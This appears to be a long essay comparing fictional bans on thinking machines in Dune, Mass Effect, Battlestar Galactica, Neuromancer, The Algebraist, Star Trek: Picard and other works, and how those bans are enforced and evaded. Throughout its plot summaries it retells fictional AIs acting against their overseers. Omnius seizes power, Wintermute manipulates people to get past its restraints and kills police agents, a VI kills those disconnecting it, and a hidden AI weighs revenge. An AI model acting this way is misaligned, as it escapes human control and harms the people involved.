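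According to Dune Wiki's *Sarah Butler*, Jehanne became pregnant in 205 B.G., four years before the Jihad. Her training let her sense that the daughter she was carrying was healthy. She went into hospital to give birth and woke from the anaesthetic to hear that the child had been too deformed to live and that the doctors had ended the pregnancy. She didn't believe them, so she searched the official records and found that the hospital's director, a computer that could program itself, had a secret policy of unjustified abortions.

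According to Neo Encyclopedia Wiki, further investigation showed that such machines had been controlling society for centuries and had altered the emotions and intellects of whole planetary populations. The chief priestess of Komos then questioned a leading computer engineer, who told her that his machines deserved more reverence than her goddess. He was about to spit on the goddess's image when the priestess killed him with a ceremonial knife. The next day the priestesses began to preach a jihad against the machines and "all who find their gods within them".

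Jehanne opposed the war because she knew what it would be like, but she let the movement use her name and led it for its first twenty years, taking care to spare lives on both sides. After her death, this restraint disappeared. Driftless Area Review's *Commonplace Book* (2026) quotes the *Encyclopedia*'s verdict that the Jihad then "had no higher objective than the destruction of the computers" and dwindled as it ran out of targets.

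This version includes elements of each reading of Herbert. The engineer's contempt for the priestess recalls the god of machine-logic, and the movement becomes little more than a mob after it loses its leader. It also adds a machine that does wrong by itself. The hospital computer had the authority to decide who should be born, and it secretly used that authority to kill healthy children without orders from any human.

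According to another *Encyclopedia* entry, quoted by Driftless Area Review, the Bene Gesserit sponsored the campaign, which removed "a rival power of futurological control", a competitor in predicting and steering the future. Herbert's novels do not go this far. The Reverend Mother tells Paul that the schools began after the revolt. If so, the Bene Gesserit could not have organised it, but her word is weak evidence because she would say the same if they had.

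In a message that Gwern reproduces, McNelly recalled that he and Herbert had planned to write a novel about the Jihad that would broadly follow the *Encyclopedia*. He said Herbert had agreed to his outline but died before they could continue. McNelly had no written notes from Herbert to support this. The Herbert estate has since declared that the *Encyclopedia* describes an alternative universe and is not part of the official story.

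### The prequels and the machine ruler Omnius

The official story now comes from Brian Herbert, Frank's son, and the novelist Kevin J. Anderson. Their trilogy *Legends of Dune* (2002–2004) makes the Jihad a war against an artificial mind called Omnius.

The prologue to the first volume, which Powell's reproduces, begins with a human empire that has grown lazy because machines do all its everyday work. Twenty ambitious rebels who call themselves the Titans decide to seize it. Their programmer, Barbarossa, gives the empire's obedient machines some human characteristics, including the ambition to conquer, and the Titans use them to take over most of the known galaxy. Later they have their brains moved into mechanical bodies to go on ruling. After a century, a Titan named Xerxes gives the AI network too much access because he wants more time for his pleasures. The network, which names itself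 Omnius, seizes his planet and then the rest of the Titans' worlds, and holds them for a thousand years.

The revolt begins when a robot named Erasmus murders Manion Butler, a small child. The Jihad takes its name from the boy's mother, Serena Butler. The war lasts nearly a century and ends in human victory.

Brian Herbert and Anderson reflect the line about "other men with machines" in the Titans, who are such men and rule first. But the Titans lose their independent rule long before the war starts, and the people in the trilogy are fighting a machine that has enslaved them and sees no value in human life.

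Frank Herbert probably did not plan this. In an interview that Gwern quotes, Brian Herbert says he found his father's notes for a seventh *Dune* novel in two safe-deposit boxes, and Anderson says that other boxes of notes were used for a different set of prequels. Neither mentions notes on the Jihad. Killer machines do appear in Frank Herbert's own *God Emperor of Dune*, where a young woman named Siona has a vision of them hunting down the last humans in their burrows. The vision shows a possible future that Leto's long tyranny is supposed to prevent, so it is not evidence about the Jihad, but Herbert took the danger seriously enough to build a plot on it.

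### What changes when the machine is the enemy

With Omnius in charge, the Jihad becomes the self-defence of slaves against a murderous master, which needs no philosophy to justify it. This removes most of Herbert's moral doubts about the Jihad, such as whether the rebels were fanatics or whether the Bene Gesserit had something to gain. Gwern's page mocks this version, joking that nobody in a zombie film rallies the survivors by objecting to zombies setting their guidelines.

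The scope of the ban is also harder to explain in the prequels. To prevent another Omnius, people would only need to outlaw independent artificial minds. They would have no need to worry about human replacement in general or feel uneasy about a fencing machine. People who had been slaves for a thousand years might well ban anything that reminded them of their masters, including much that was harmless, but that would make the wider ban an overreaction. In Herbert's novels, the wider ban is what the rebels wanted all along.

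The prequels give humanity a much better reason to fight the machines than Herbert does, but a weaker reason to ban them forever. Omnius came to power because Barbarossa made machines ambitious and Xerxes was careless about access. Before that, machines had served the old empire obediently. This could suggest that people should build machines without ambition and guard the controls. In Herbert's version, the machines did what people had asked of them, and people lost their independence as a result. There is no similar mistake to correct, and better engineering would only strengthen the temptation to depend on them.

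The prologue still keeps part of this older worry, since humanity had stopped thinking and dreaming before any machine rebelled. But the trilogy then introduces a villain, Omnius, who is easier to remember than the laziness that came before him.

### The screen versions

The television series *Dune: Prophecy* (2024) follows the prequels. It draws on *Sisterhood of Dune* (2012), a later novel by Brian Herbert and Anderson set eighty years after the final defeat of Omnius's armies. The series opens with the war between humans and thinking machines, then turns to the sisterhood that will become the Bene Gesserit. Viewers therefore learn that people fought machines, but little about the men who owned them.

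Denis Villeneuve's films *Dune* (2021) and *Dune: Part Two* (2024) don't mention the Butlerian Jihad. The first film keeps Paul's test with the box but leaves out the conversation about machines that follows it in the novel. Mentats appear, but neither film explains why the empire relies on them.

The third film has not opened as of early December 2026. *The Final Trailer for Dune* (Parlevliet, 2026) gives the release date of *Dune: Part Three* as 18 December in North America and from 16 December elsewhere. The film adapts *Dune Messiah* but is set nearly two decades after Paul seized power, not twelve years as in the book. Jason Momoa plays Hayt, who in the novel is a Mentat grown from a dead man's body, so Villeneuve could explain why the empire needs human computers. The published premise is about Paul's ruthless reign and a conspiracy against him, but does not mention thinking machines.

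## Where do these worlds draw the line between a tool and a mind?

Herbert's commandment forbids machines "in the likeness" of a human mind but doesn't specify how close the likeness has to be. Enforcing such a ban would require a test for which machines are legal. Five of these worlds each suggest a different one: the age of the invention, its likeness to a human mind, whether it is self-aware and can learn, whether it is connected to other machines, and how intelligent it may become.

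Four devices show how the tests differ: a pocket calculator, a chess program on a laptop, a ship's navigation computer, and an AI agent like those in use in 2026. An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a user, plans the steps and carries them out with other software, often with little supervision.

### The age of the invention

The 271-year rule in *Erewhon* judges a machine only by when it was invented. If a country adopted the rule in 2026, the cutoff would be 1755. Sailors could keep the octant, an instrument from about 1731 that measures the height of the sun, but not the sextant, a close relative from the late 1750s. Bicycles and refrigerators would also be illegal, but a mechanical adding machine like the one Blaise Pascal built in the 1640s would be legal.

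Erewhon's rule probably excludes every thinking machine, because nobody had built one by the cutoff and every later invention is illegal. It also bans nearly every harmless machine, while permitting old dangers such as cannon. An inspector would find only repairs difficult to judge, since the law forbids improvements as well as inventions, and a miller who replaces a worn gear with a better one has arguably broken it.

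### Likeness to a human mind

An inspector in the world of *Dune* could compare a machine with people by its results or by how it works. A calculator does a clerk's sums without anything like a clerk's thoughts. A chess program may beat a grandmaster by examining millions of positions, which no human player can do. Both machines resemble a mind if the inspector goes by results, but not if the inspector goes by how they work.

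The empire seems to judge machines by their results, since its ban covers plain computers. A pocket calculator is a small computer, so it is probably illegal, although the Reverend Mother's version of the commandment might allow it. The ban therefore also covers much ordinary, useful equipment, such as a payroll program or a library catalogue.

The ban in *Dune* also allows some very dangerous weapons. Early in the novel, an assassin tries to kill Paul with a hunter-seeker, a floating needle that a hidden operator steers from nearby. Because a person steers it, the weapon doesn't imitate a mind. The great families also own nuclear weapons, which they may keep but, under a separate treaty, may not use against people.

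### Self-awareness and learning

*Mass Effect* has the most explicit rule of the five. The *ME2 Codex*, a transcript of the encyclopedia inside the second game, distinguishes the self-aware AIs that the Citadel outlaws from "virtual intelligence" (VI), a legal kind of user interface that any software shop sells. A VI can hold a natural conversation, filter calls, arrange meetings or search the galaxy's data network, but it isn't self-aware and can't learn or act independently.

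An inspector in this universe could look for an AI's hardware, because every AI needs a special quantum computer called a blue box. Conversation would not help much, since a VI can convincingly imitate a sentient being. An AI can't travel over a network, and without its box it is only a set of files. Loading those files into another box produces a different personality. Real AI programs have no such hardware marker, since their owners can copy them from one computer to another.

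People in the *Mass Effect* universe have also tried to test for AI directly. According to Mass Effect Wiki, humanity's government built an experimental AI named Eliza, and her operating data later became the basis for a "supposedly working" AI detector.

A machine can be legal under this rule and still kill people. Security companies use armed robots called mechs, which run on extremely limited VIs. According to the *ME2 Codex*, a mech that meets someone with a gun immediately switches to lethal weapons, and it may skip the warning if the situation turns violent quickly. Mechs are legal because they are not self-aware, while a self-aware machine would be illegal even if it were friendly and had never hurt anyone.

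The geth are a network of programs that become more intelligent when they are close together, so an inspector who tested one alone could badly underestimate what a thousand could do.

The rule also raises a moral problem that Erewhon's does not. Advocacy groups in the games argue that AIs deserve the same rights as anyone else because they are living, conscious beings, which is much the same quality that makes them illegal. Mass Effect Wiki describes a recording from 1896, the year the war between the geth and their makers ended. In it, armed officers have come to destroy the last AIs on the Citadel, which are housed in three unarmed mechs. One mech protests that this is unlawful because the authorities have not yet heard their appeal. An officer answers that the ruling Council will never overturn its own edict, and the officers shoot all three.

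### Connection to a network

The ban in *Battlestar Galactica* applies to computer networks, so no one has to decide what a mind is. In their first war with the Cylons, the Twelve Colonies of humanity found that the enemy could break into networked computers. According to Battlestar Wiki, they therefore built their first twelve battlestars, enormous warships, with antiquated technology. By the start of the series, most of the fleet has gone back to networks, but the commanders of *Galactica*, one of the original twelve, have never allowed one. When a government minister, Laura Roslin, asks for a network that students can use, Commander William Adama refuses.

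The Cylons then attack through the fleet's software. Battlestar Wiki's *Colonial Defense Mainframe* explains that the scientist Gaius Baltar created a new navigation program, which the fleet distributed in an upgrade. His lover, a Cylon agent in human form, used him to gain access to the program and the fleet's databases. The program contains a backdoor that lets Cylon ships send a command to disable any vessel running it. Fighters and battlestars lose power together and cannot defend themselves.

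*Galactica* has a copy of the program too, but according to Battlestar Wiki's *Colonial Computer History*, it only works on a network, and nobody aboard has ever loaded it. The ship is still nearly destroyed. It has no ammunition because it is about to be retired, and a nuclear missile hits one of its flight pods. The second-in-command puts out the fires by opening the burning section to space, which kills 85 of the crew. But the ship's computers still work individually. *Galactica* jumps to a weapons depot, rearms, and shields a fleet of about 50,000 civilian survivors while they escape.

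The old rule saved the ship, though another battlestar, *Pegasus*, survived without following it because its computers happened to be offline during the attack. In both cases, the Cylons' command had nothing to act on.

The rule later becomes a problem in an emergency. A few weeks after the attack, *Galactica* loses track of the civilian fleet while a Cylon warship is close by. The ship's separate computers would need twelve hours to work out where to go, so Lieutenant Felix Gaeta links four of them and gets the answer in ten minutes. He has put software barriers between them, but a Cylon virus breaks through the last one just as he disconnects the network. The crew think they have removed the virus, but part of it survives and spends weeks learning the ship's weaknesses, until it could let out all the air or turn the guns on the civilians. To remove it, they have to erase every hard drive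 and restore backups from before the war.

An inspector can check this rule by looking for cables and transmitters. But the rule bans harmless things, including Roslin's network for students, and would allow a brilliant machine that is not connected to a network. It also fails to detect Cylons who look human. Baltar gave his Cylon lover access to the fleet's secrets, so she did not need a network connection.

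### A cap on growth

The law in *Neuromancer* limits how intelligent an AI can be, although TV Tropes describes it as a ban on fully self-aware AI. The novel's characters talk about AIs getting smarter, and Wintermute, one of its two main AIs, has limited Swiss citizenship. It would be strange to grant citizenship to something that was legal only because it wasn't self-aware.

To enforce a cap, an inspector would have to measure an AI's intelligence repeatedly, but it isn't clear what to measure. A chess program that trains by playing against itself can become far stronger overnight and still be unable to do anything else. A strict inspector might forbid that improvement, along with an upgrade that helped a medical system recognise more diseases.

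A cap also does not prevent the harm an AI can do at its present level. Wintermute recruits a gang of criminals and kills several people before it has grown at all. It plans to merge with Neuromancer, the other AI owned by the same family company. Someone who inspected them separately would find two legal machines, although together they could become the superintelligence that the law is meant to prevent. Testing the geth one at a time has a similar problem.

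### Four machines under five rules

| Rule | Pocket calculator | Chess program | Ship's navigation computer | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (*Erewhon*) | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Likeness to a mind (*Dune*) | Probably illegal | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Self-awareness and learning (*Mass Effect*) | Legal | Legal | Legal | Unclear |
| Network connection (*Battlestar Galactica*) | Legal | Legal if the laptop is offline | Legal if it stands alone | Illegal in normal use |
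| Cap on growth (*Neuromancer*) | Legal | Legal, unless its training counts as growth | Legal | Legal until it becomes more intelligent |

Most of the disagreements come from what each society feared. The three worlds that worry about what machines might do have no reason to forbid a pocket calculator, since nobody expects one to seize power. But the rebels in *Dune* objected to people handing over their thinking, and someone who always uses a calculator has handed over a little of it. The Erewhonians feared how fast machines were improving, and by that reasoning a calculator is a step toward something worse.

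The navigation computer divides the worlds in the same way, although it does much more important work. *Galactica* has one and couldn't have escaped without it. In *Dune*, such a machine would do the job of the Guild's navigators, so the commandment forbids it. Connecting *Galactica*'s navigation computer to the ship's other computers would break the *Battlestar Galactica* rule but would not bring it any closer to having a mind.

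The AI agent is the hardest case, especially under the rule in *Mass Effect*. It can't be a VI, because it acts independently. To be an AI in the games' sense, it would have to be self-aware, and there is no accepted test for that in a real machine. It's also debatable whether an agent learns, since the model inside it usually stays the same while it works, but the agent may keep notes and use them later. It could easily be neither an AI nor a VI, because neither definition covers a machine that learns and acts independently without being self-aware. The games' writers probably assumed that these abilities would appear together.

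Under the network rule, the agent is illegal mainly because people normally run it in a distant data centre and have it work through other programs. The same agent on an isolated computer would be legal and just as clever, though it could do less. The *Neuromancer* rule is more lenient, but it would be hard to apply if a user asked the agent to write better software for its successor, because the successor might count as a more intelligent version of the same AI or as a new one.

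The two rules that are easiest to check, age and connection, don't test whether a machine has a mind. The other three are closer to what people feared, but they depend on somebody's judgment, which gives the owner of a forbidden machine a reason to call it something else.

### The same machine under another name

In *Warhammer 40,000*, the human empire's Treaty of Mars forbids all machine intelligence, yet according to TV Tropes AIs run some of its most destructive weapons. The Adeptus Mechanicus, the priesthood in charge of technology, calls these AIs "machine spirits". It teaches that every human-made device has such a spirit, and that a Land Raider, a battle tank that can drive and shoot without a crew, has an especially holy one. Because the term covers every machine, it can't distinguish the ones that think from the ones that don't.

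In *Star Trek: Picard*, whether a mind is banned depends on what it is made of. The Federation has banned synthetic life-forms, which have artificial bodies, but Starfleet still employs sapient holograms, which are made of light. One captain's ship has five of them, with jobs such as navigation and medicine. TV Tropes supposes that holograms were legal as long as they stayed under certain restrictions.

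In *Dune*, Herbert accommodates the machines of the planet Ix more through vagueness than by giving them a new name. In the glossary, he ranks Ix among the leaders in machine culture and mentions that it escaped the more severe effects of the Jihad, but for an explanation he refers the reader to an invented history book. Thousands of years later, in *God Emperor of Dune*, Leto records his journals with an Ixian machine that takes down his thoughts. He admits that the Ixians make questionable devices and is grateful for them. He also tells Siona that such machines are dangerous because they let people do more things without thinking, which is close to the original case for the Jihad.

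The Ixians are already trying to build a machine that can replace the Guild's navigators. By *Heretics of Dune* (1984), set about fifteen centuries later, their machine lets ships travel without a human navigator. Such a machine is hard to reconcile with any strict reading of the commandment. The category "questionable" is convenient for a ruler like Leto because it lets him use a device himself and still condemn others for using it.

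EDI, the ship's AI in *Mass Effect 2*, passes as a legal virtual intelligence (VI). Cerberus, an outlawed human-supremacist group, secretly builds her into the *Normandy SR-2*, a warship for the games' hero, Commander Shepard. TV Tropes' *Characters / Mass Effect 2 Normandy Crew* traces her origin to a VI on Earth's moon that got out of control and killed people when they tried to disconnect it. The games include hints that someone had already turned that VI into a true AI. Cerberus rebuilt it as EDI using alien technology.

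Cerberus doesn't trust her either. According to Mass Effect Wiki's *Normandy SR-2*, it gives her behavioural blocks, which the crew call shackles, and limits her to electronic warfare so that she can't control the rest of the ship. When aliens abduct most of the crew, the pilot, Joker, has to connect her to the main systems. She could then betray everyone aboard, but she stays loyal and helps run the ship.

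A careful inspection would expose EDI's disguise, because her hardware is in a room behind the medical bay. Shepard's crew know what she is, and many of them worry about it. According to TV Tropes, outsiders take her for an ordinary VI because they assume that no sane person would let a true AI run a warship. Even Samantha Traynor, who serves aboard in Mass Effect 3, compliments the ship's voice before learning that it belongs to an AI, and then apologises to EDI for her remarks.

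## How are the bans enforced, and do they hold?

EDI stays hidden because no official looks behind the *Normandy*'s medical bay. Other societies do more to enforce their bans. The empire in Iain M. Banks's *The Algebraist* hunts down AIs that survived a war. The Turing Registry in *Neuromancer* lets companies own AIs but watches the AIs for signs of growth. In *The Creator*, the United States bombs countries that never agreed to its ban. Dath ilan, a world invented by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, hides the idea of AI from nearly everyone. Of these four methods, only dath ilan's seems to work as its rulers intended.

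### Hunting the survivors

The Mercatoria, the empire that rules most of the galaxy in *The Algebraist*, blames AIs for the Machine War. According to TV Tropes, it has a government department to find and destroy the remaining AIs.

Banks opens his first chapter with a hunt, told from the AI's point of view. The AI is hiding in the cloud of icy debris around the edge of a planetary system, one dark speck among a vast number. At least three ships are sweeping the cloud with lasers, lump by lump. Each time the beams stop, the AI hopes the searchers have given up. Then it makes out the pattern of their search grid and watches the grid move slowly towards it.

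The hunters succeed mainly because they are patient. The AI reckons that they might need a moment or a millennium, but won't leave until they have found it or made sure that nothing is there. It also realises that it chose a bad hiding place, since the ice cloud was almost the first place they looked. Many other AIs had made the same choice.

Banks doesn't show this AI harming anyone, but the AI admits to itself that it might build, multiply and attack if the ships left. It thinks this would be just revenge for the hunters' "generacide", its word for the killing of its whole kind. The hunters' fear is therefore reasonable, but their hunt is a large part of the reason the AI is a threat.

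Other AIs survive by living among people. The novel's first narrator is the head gardener at the country house of its hero, the scholar Fassin Taak. At the end of the book, Taak learns that the gardener, an old friend, is an AI that had been working in his family's garden while the empire's ships searched the ice.

AIs are also safe with the Dwellers, a species billions of years old that lives in the clouds of giant planets. The Mercatoria doesn't control them and can't safely search their cities. When a warlord threatens the Dwellers late in the novel, they wreck his fleet.

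### Watching the legal machines

The Turing Registry doesn't have to search for AIs, because their owners must register them. TV Tropes describes firewalls that keep the AIs off the wider network and regular reformatting to stop them drifting from their intended purpose. Every AI also has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead" that can destroy it, according to the Dixie Flatline, a dead hacker whose recorded mind advises Case.

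Wintermute gets past the controls on it with human help, first from its makers. Marie-France Tessier, a founder of the company that owns it, commissioned both Wintermute, housed in Berne, and Neuromancer, housed in Rio de Janeiro. She seems to have built into Wintermute a compulsion to unite with Neuromancer.

Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it finds people who can. It starts with Corto, a former soldier whose treatment in a psychiatric hospital relies on a computer. Wintermute builds a new personality for him, called Armitage, and Armitage hires Case and a mercenary named Molly. Case was a gifted hacker until former employers damaged his nerves. Armitage pays to repair them, but has the surgeons plant sacs of poison in Case's blood vessels that will undo the repair if he doesn't finish the job.

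For the job, Case uses a Chinese military virus to break through the company's network defences, while Molly enters the family's home on an orbiting resort, where someone must speak a password to a terminal. Wintermute's makers designed it so that it could never know the password. This guards against a machine acting alone, but it fails once Lady 3Jane, a daughter of the family, agrees to say the word.

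Three agents of the Turing police trace Case to the resort and arrest him before the break-in. Wintermute takes over the resort's maintenance machines and uses them to kill all three agents, and the merger goes ahead before the Registry can stop it.

To an outsider, Wintermute's early steps would have looked like a rich man hiring criminals. To catch it sooner, an inspector would have had to track its money and its contacts with people, which is a much bigger job than checking a machine.

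Gibson leaves open whether the ban was worth enforcing. The merged mind tells Case that it is now the whole matrix, the worldwide computer network, and that it has found another of its kind in the Alpha Centauri system. When Case asks how things are different, it says they aren't. Perhaps the Registry had been guarding against a danger that didn't exist. But the answer isn't very reassuring, because it comes very soon after the merger and from the only party that gained by it.

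### War on a country that allows AI

The countries of New Asia in *The Creator* never adopted the American ban. Robots there farm, police the streets and serve as monks, and many people treat them as neighbours or family.

The Americans enforce their ban abroad with NOMAD, an enormous armed station that passes over New Asia, scans the ground with a beam of light and fires missiles at what it finds. They also try to kill the designer of New Asia's AI, known as Nirmata. Joshua Taylor, a soldier, goes undercover to find Nirmata and marries Maya, whom the Americans believe to be Nirmata's daughter. When an American raid goes wrong, NOMAD fires on the boats carrying people away, and Taylor believes that Maya, who is pregnant, has died.

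Five years later the army sends Taylor back to destroy a new weapon that could bring NOMAD down. The weapon is a robot child who can control other machines from a distance. He calls her Alphie and can't bring himself to kill her. He later learns that Maya was Nirmata and modelled the child on a scan of their unborn baby. Taylor and Alphie board NOMAD and destroy it, and he dies there.

The Americans' argument for attacking is that if a single AI anywhere could wipe out humanity, a ban that stops at the border protects nobody. This holds only if New Asia's machines are really that dangerous, and the film gives little sign of it, since the machines mostly defend themselves. The attacks also give New Asia a strong reason to build something that can disable American weapons, and it creates Alphie in response to NOMAD.

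### Keeping the idea secret

Yudkowsky, an American who argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, introduced dath ilan in "My April Fools' Day Confession" (2014), a blog post in which he pretends to come from there. He later put characters from dath ilan into other worlds, in long stories he co-wrote online. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects his passages about dath ilan's AI policy.

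In one of these passages, set a few generations before the main stories, the chief of the Keepers goes to the government in secret. Keepers are people whose job is to think about ideas that could be dangerous to know. She first meets with the nine Legislators, who then call the 324 Representatives to an emergency closed assembly. She tells them that the universe is more dangerous than anyone had hoped and that Civilization must turn from thriving towards surviving.

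She proposes that the government slow or halt several major technologies and enforce this with more electronic surveillance than anybody had ever considered allowing. She also proposes that about a fifth of the world's clever people, present and future, pretend to burn out or retire, then work on a secret project under maximum security. She could explain the reasons to the Representatives, but she warns that this would add a noticeable risk because nobody has yet set up ways to stop the information from spreading.

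She never mentions AI in this passage, and Yudkowsky leaves outsiders to infer it. The narrator of the blog post remembers that nobody at home discussed advanced machine intelligence, though the serious people there must have thought of it. He also remembers that computing stopped advancing about ten years before he left, though he is fairly sure dath ilan could have made faster chips. When an interviewer asked Yudkowsky about the world's biggest problem, he answered, still in character, that he would assume it was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a humanlike range of abilities.

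The people of dath ilan have also deliberately forgotten their history, and a vast effort called the Great Screen keeps some kinds of knowledge out of their textbooks. Keltham, a young man from dath ilan who finds himself in a world with real gods, wonders whether the Great Screen was meant to stop people from praying to gods. He finds it odd that he never came across speculation about "hypothetical superagents", since plenty of people could have thought of the idea. Hiding history would make sense if it contained early work on AI or an account of how people first came to fear it.

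The Keepers can steer the public without giving orders. Dath ilan makes many decisions with prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of a policy. The Keepers have bet against teaching ordinary children more computer science. The only reason they give is that people would later vote it had been a bad idea. Projects the Keepers bet against mostly don't happen.

This ban is presumably temporary. The secret project is apparently working on alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and dath ilan presumably means to build one when it has the answer. A society that never wanted AI could use the same method, which has an advantage over an ordinary law because people can't easily break a ban on something they have never thought of.

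The secrecy is weak because a clever person can notice what is missing, and dath ilan makes this easier by teaching everyone much of the theory. The narrator learned about agents that can modify themselves, and he says his general education let him draw many correct conclusions as soon as someone on Earth mentioned AI. He suspects that the serious people wanted as many people as possible to check the basic theory for mistakes. Teaching the theory allows this checking, but it also risks a bright teenager working out what is hidden.

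Yudkowsky appears confident that the plan would work. Nearly everyone who dies in dath ilan is frozen, and markets in which the Keepers may trade put the chance that these people will be revived at 97%. According to a note in the collection, Yudkowsky confirmed that this also means dath ilan would solve alignment in 97% of cases. The figure is his estimate for a world he invented, so it can't show that secrecy works. Dath ilan also has advantages that most worlds lack: a single Civilization with no rival powers, and citizens who trust the Keepers enough to leave the secrets alone.

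### Fear without a law

The Strugatskys' Noon Universe has no general law against thinking machines and almost no enforcement. TV Tropes infers from brief references in *Far Rainbow* and *Beetle in the Anthill* that the Massachusetts Machine improved so fast in the four minutes it ran that the engineers stopped it only at the last moment. The characters who know about the machine speak of it almost with dread.

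This arrangement takes far less effort to enforce than any other in these worlds, because it relies on fear rather than police or surveillance, and the only mind anyone has switched off is the machine's. It may even be harder to evade than a law, since fear has no legal definition in which a company's lawyers could find a loophole.

The Noon Universe's ban depends on everyone who could build such a machine sharing the fear of it. One engineer who thinks the first team panicked would be enough to end the ban. That engineer would have a fair point, because the machine in Massachusetts ran for only four minutes and nobody found out what it would have done next. People who remember the event may find the memory convincing, but their grandchildren will know it only as a story. The society is also peaceful and prosperous, so few people have much to gain from building a forbidden machine, which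 probably helps more than the fear does.

### How the bans fail

The people who enforce a ban are often the first to break it. In *The Algebraist*, Taak's uncle tells him that the government, the Mercatoria, is sending an "emissarial projection" to speak with him. This is a huge branching set of statements, questions and answers, sent across space by laser and loaded into a machine that can then hold what seems like an intelligent conversation. The uncle calls it as close to an AI as the law allows. According to TV Tropes, the Mercatoria also makes real AIs, under heavy restraint, for extreme circumstances. In *The Creator*, American troops send talking robot bombs running at the enemy. In the later books of Dan Simmons's Hyperion Cantos, a church forbids AI while its highest leaders secretly serve the AIs.

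Rulers who use banned machines can excuse it by saying that they are careful, or by calling the machines something else, as the priests of *Warhammer 40,000* do. Either way, their subjects may conclude from their example that the technology is useful enough to be worth the risk.

A ban can also fail because a rival never agreed to it. In the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase*, a machine war has destroyed Earth. The Jovian Republic, around Jupiter, bans every AI with general intelligence, while the Autonomists further out treat such AIs as equals. The ban does little to protect the Republic's citizens, because their neighbours ignore it. In the *X* series of computer games, Earth bans research into general AI after its terraforming drones turn on it. It then ends up at war, partly because it suspects aliens and other humans of doing that research, a suspicion that would be hard to disprove.

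Some thinking machines evade the bans by hiding. Taak's gardener is the gentlest example, but TV Tropes lists several others. In *Alien: Resurrection* (1997), a crew member named Call is one of the last androids of a kind that the authorities outlawed after an uprising. In an episode of the television series *Andromeda*, a planet that overthrew its AI rulers attacks AIs wherever it finds them, unaware that one of its best agents is an android. If an android can do that job for years unnoticed, either the hunters are bad at detecting androids or the difference between androids and people matters less than they think.

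The first three failures let AIs exist despite the ban. In the fourth, people discover that someone staged the catastrophe that justified the ban, and this discovery can end it.

### The attack on Mars and the end of the Federation's ban

In *Star Trek: Picard*, the Federation is using synthetic workers at Mars in 2385 to build a fleet to rescue the Romulans from an exploding star. Fourteen member species have threatened to leave the Federation over the rescue, according to Memory Alpha, a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia.

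Then the workers attack the people around them. They bombard the planet and ignite vapours in its upper atmosphere, which are still burning years later. Memory Delta, another fan encyclopedia, puts the final death toll at 92,143. The attack destroys the shipyards, and Starfleet abandons the rescue. Jean-Luc Picard, the admiral leading it, resigns in protest.

The sources differ on what investigators concluded. According to Memory Alpha's *Mechanical life*, the official verdict was a fatal error in the operating system of this model, the A500. According to Memory Delta, nobody could determine why the workers had gone rogue. The ban looks hasty on either account, since a programming error in one model would be a reason to recall that model, and an unknown cause would be a reason to keep investigating. The Federation forbade anyone to create synthetic life, stopped the research and took apart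 the androids it had, including B-4, an old prototype that had nothing to do with Mars. It later allowed theoretical work.

The attack was really the work of the Zhat Vash, a secret group within Romulan intelligence. Long ago they found a message from an earlier civilisation that seemed to warn of what synthetic life would become. They hijacked the workers to frighten the Federation into a ban, which helped to doom many of their own people, who were waiting for the rescue ships. Commodore Oh, one of the Zhat Vash agents behind the attack, becomes Starfleet's head of security and is responsible for enforcing the ban. When two synthetic visitors from a hidden colony meet a Starfleet ship, she orders its captain to kill them, and he obeys and then kills himself.

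Despite the ban, the scientist Bruce Maddox continues the work in secret and creates Soji and Dahj, twin androids with organic bodies who believe they are human. Romulan assassins kill Dahj. Picard follows Soji to the hidden colony where Maddox made her, with a Romulan fleet close behind.

There the colonists learn that the old message was meant for synthetic beings and offers them the help of powerful machines willing to destroy organic life. Facing extermination, the colonists begin to call these machines. Picard persuades Soji to shut off the signal, Starfleet ships arrive to protect the colony, and the Romulans withdraw. The Federation lifts its ban in 2399, after Picard shows that outsiders caused the attack on Mars.

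The repeal is just in one way, because someone else was controlling the workers on Mars when they fired the weapons. But some reasons for a ban remain. The Federation has at least one good reason to be careful about building another synthetic workforce, since a foreign agency took over the one on Mars and killed 92,143 people with it. The signal is a second reason, because a handful of synthetic beings could have used it to bring about the end of organic life. The colonists had no motive to call for help until someone tried to wipe them out, but a future group might have a different motive. In the final episode, the characters mention the repeal only in passing and don't discuss either problem.

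Later generations seem to have kept some of the caution. TV Tropes notes that in *Star Trek: Discovery*, set partly in the thirty-second century, a rule still prevents a fully integrated AI from controlling a starship. The rule addresses a particular danger without requiring anyone to dismantle a person.

Whether the war in *The Algebraist* was staged is much less certain. *Picard* shows the conspirators, but the only evidence in Banks's novel is the word of an AI with a strong motive for blaming the Mercatoria, the ruling empire. The Mercatoria did benefit from the Machine War, since it came to power afterwards and its rulers credit it with the peace that followed. That gives it a motive too, but doesn't show that it faked any attacks.

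Picard was also working only fourteen years after the event, while some of the people responsible were still alive. The Machine War ended thousands of years ago, and the Mercatoria has controlled most of the evidence since then. The best independent records are in the libraries of the Dwellers, where facts are mixed with myths and gibberish. When the novel opens, Taak has just brought back material that seems to concern local events in that war, but he is drafted before he can study it.

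### What enforcement costs

The Mercatoria's victims are mostly AIs, though it treats many others badly too. SelfAwarePatterns describes it as a fairly prosperous empire that brutally represses dissent and attacks those who live outside it. Taak secretly works for its enemies, partly because of how it treats AIs, and at the end he tells the gardener, "One day we'll all be free." Banks clearly sympathizes with the Mercatoria's victims.

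Straight after the hunt in the ice, Banks introduces the warlord Luseferous, who keeps a failed assassin chained to a wall and tells him that everything he has done was "to make home safer". Luseferous isn't one of the AI hunters, but they could give the same excuse. It isn't always a bad excuse, since the AI in the ice has thought about attacking, but Banks makes it hard to take seriously by giving it to a torturer.

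*The Creator* is even more openly critical of the harm done by enforcement. American soldiers threaten children and destroy villages to reach machines that have shown no wish to invade anyone, and the film ends with crowds in New Asia cheering as NOMAD falls. Edwards makes the raids easier to condemn than they might have been. If the explosion in Los Angeles had been a deliberate attack, and New Asia's robots had been planning another, the raids would still be horrible, but the soldiers would have a much stronger case. In the Terran Confederacy stories, as TV Tropes describes them, governments go further than the Americans do. They bombard places where they suspect someone is developing AI, and sometimes the rest of the planet too, to make sure they have destroyed it.

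In *Picard*, the ban harms some people who had nothing to do with the attack or the research. Thad, the son of Picard's old friends William Riker and Deanna Troi, had a rare illness that doctors could have treated using a working android brain. The ban had left none available, and he died. The season presents this as a clear injustice. Nobody in the story has to defend the ban to Thad's parents, but a defender could argue that preventing another attack like the one on Mars justifies a few such deaths.

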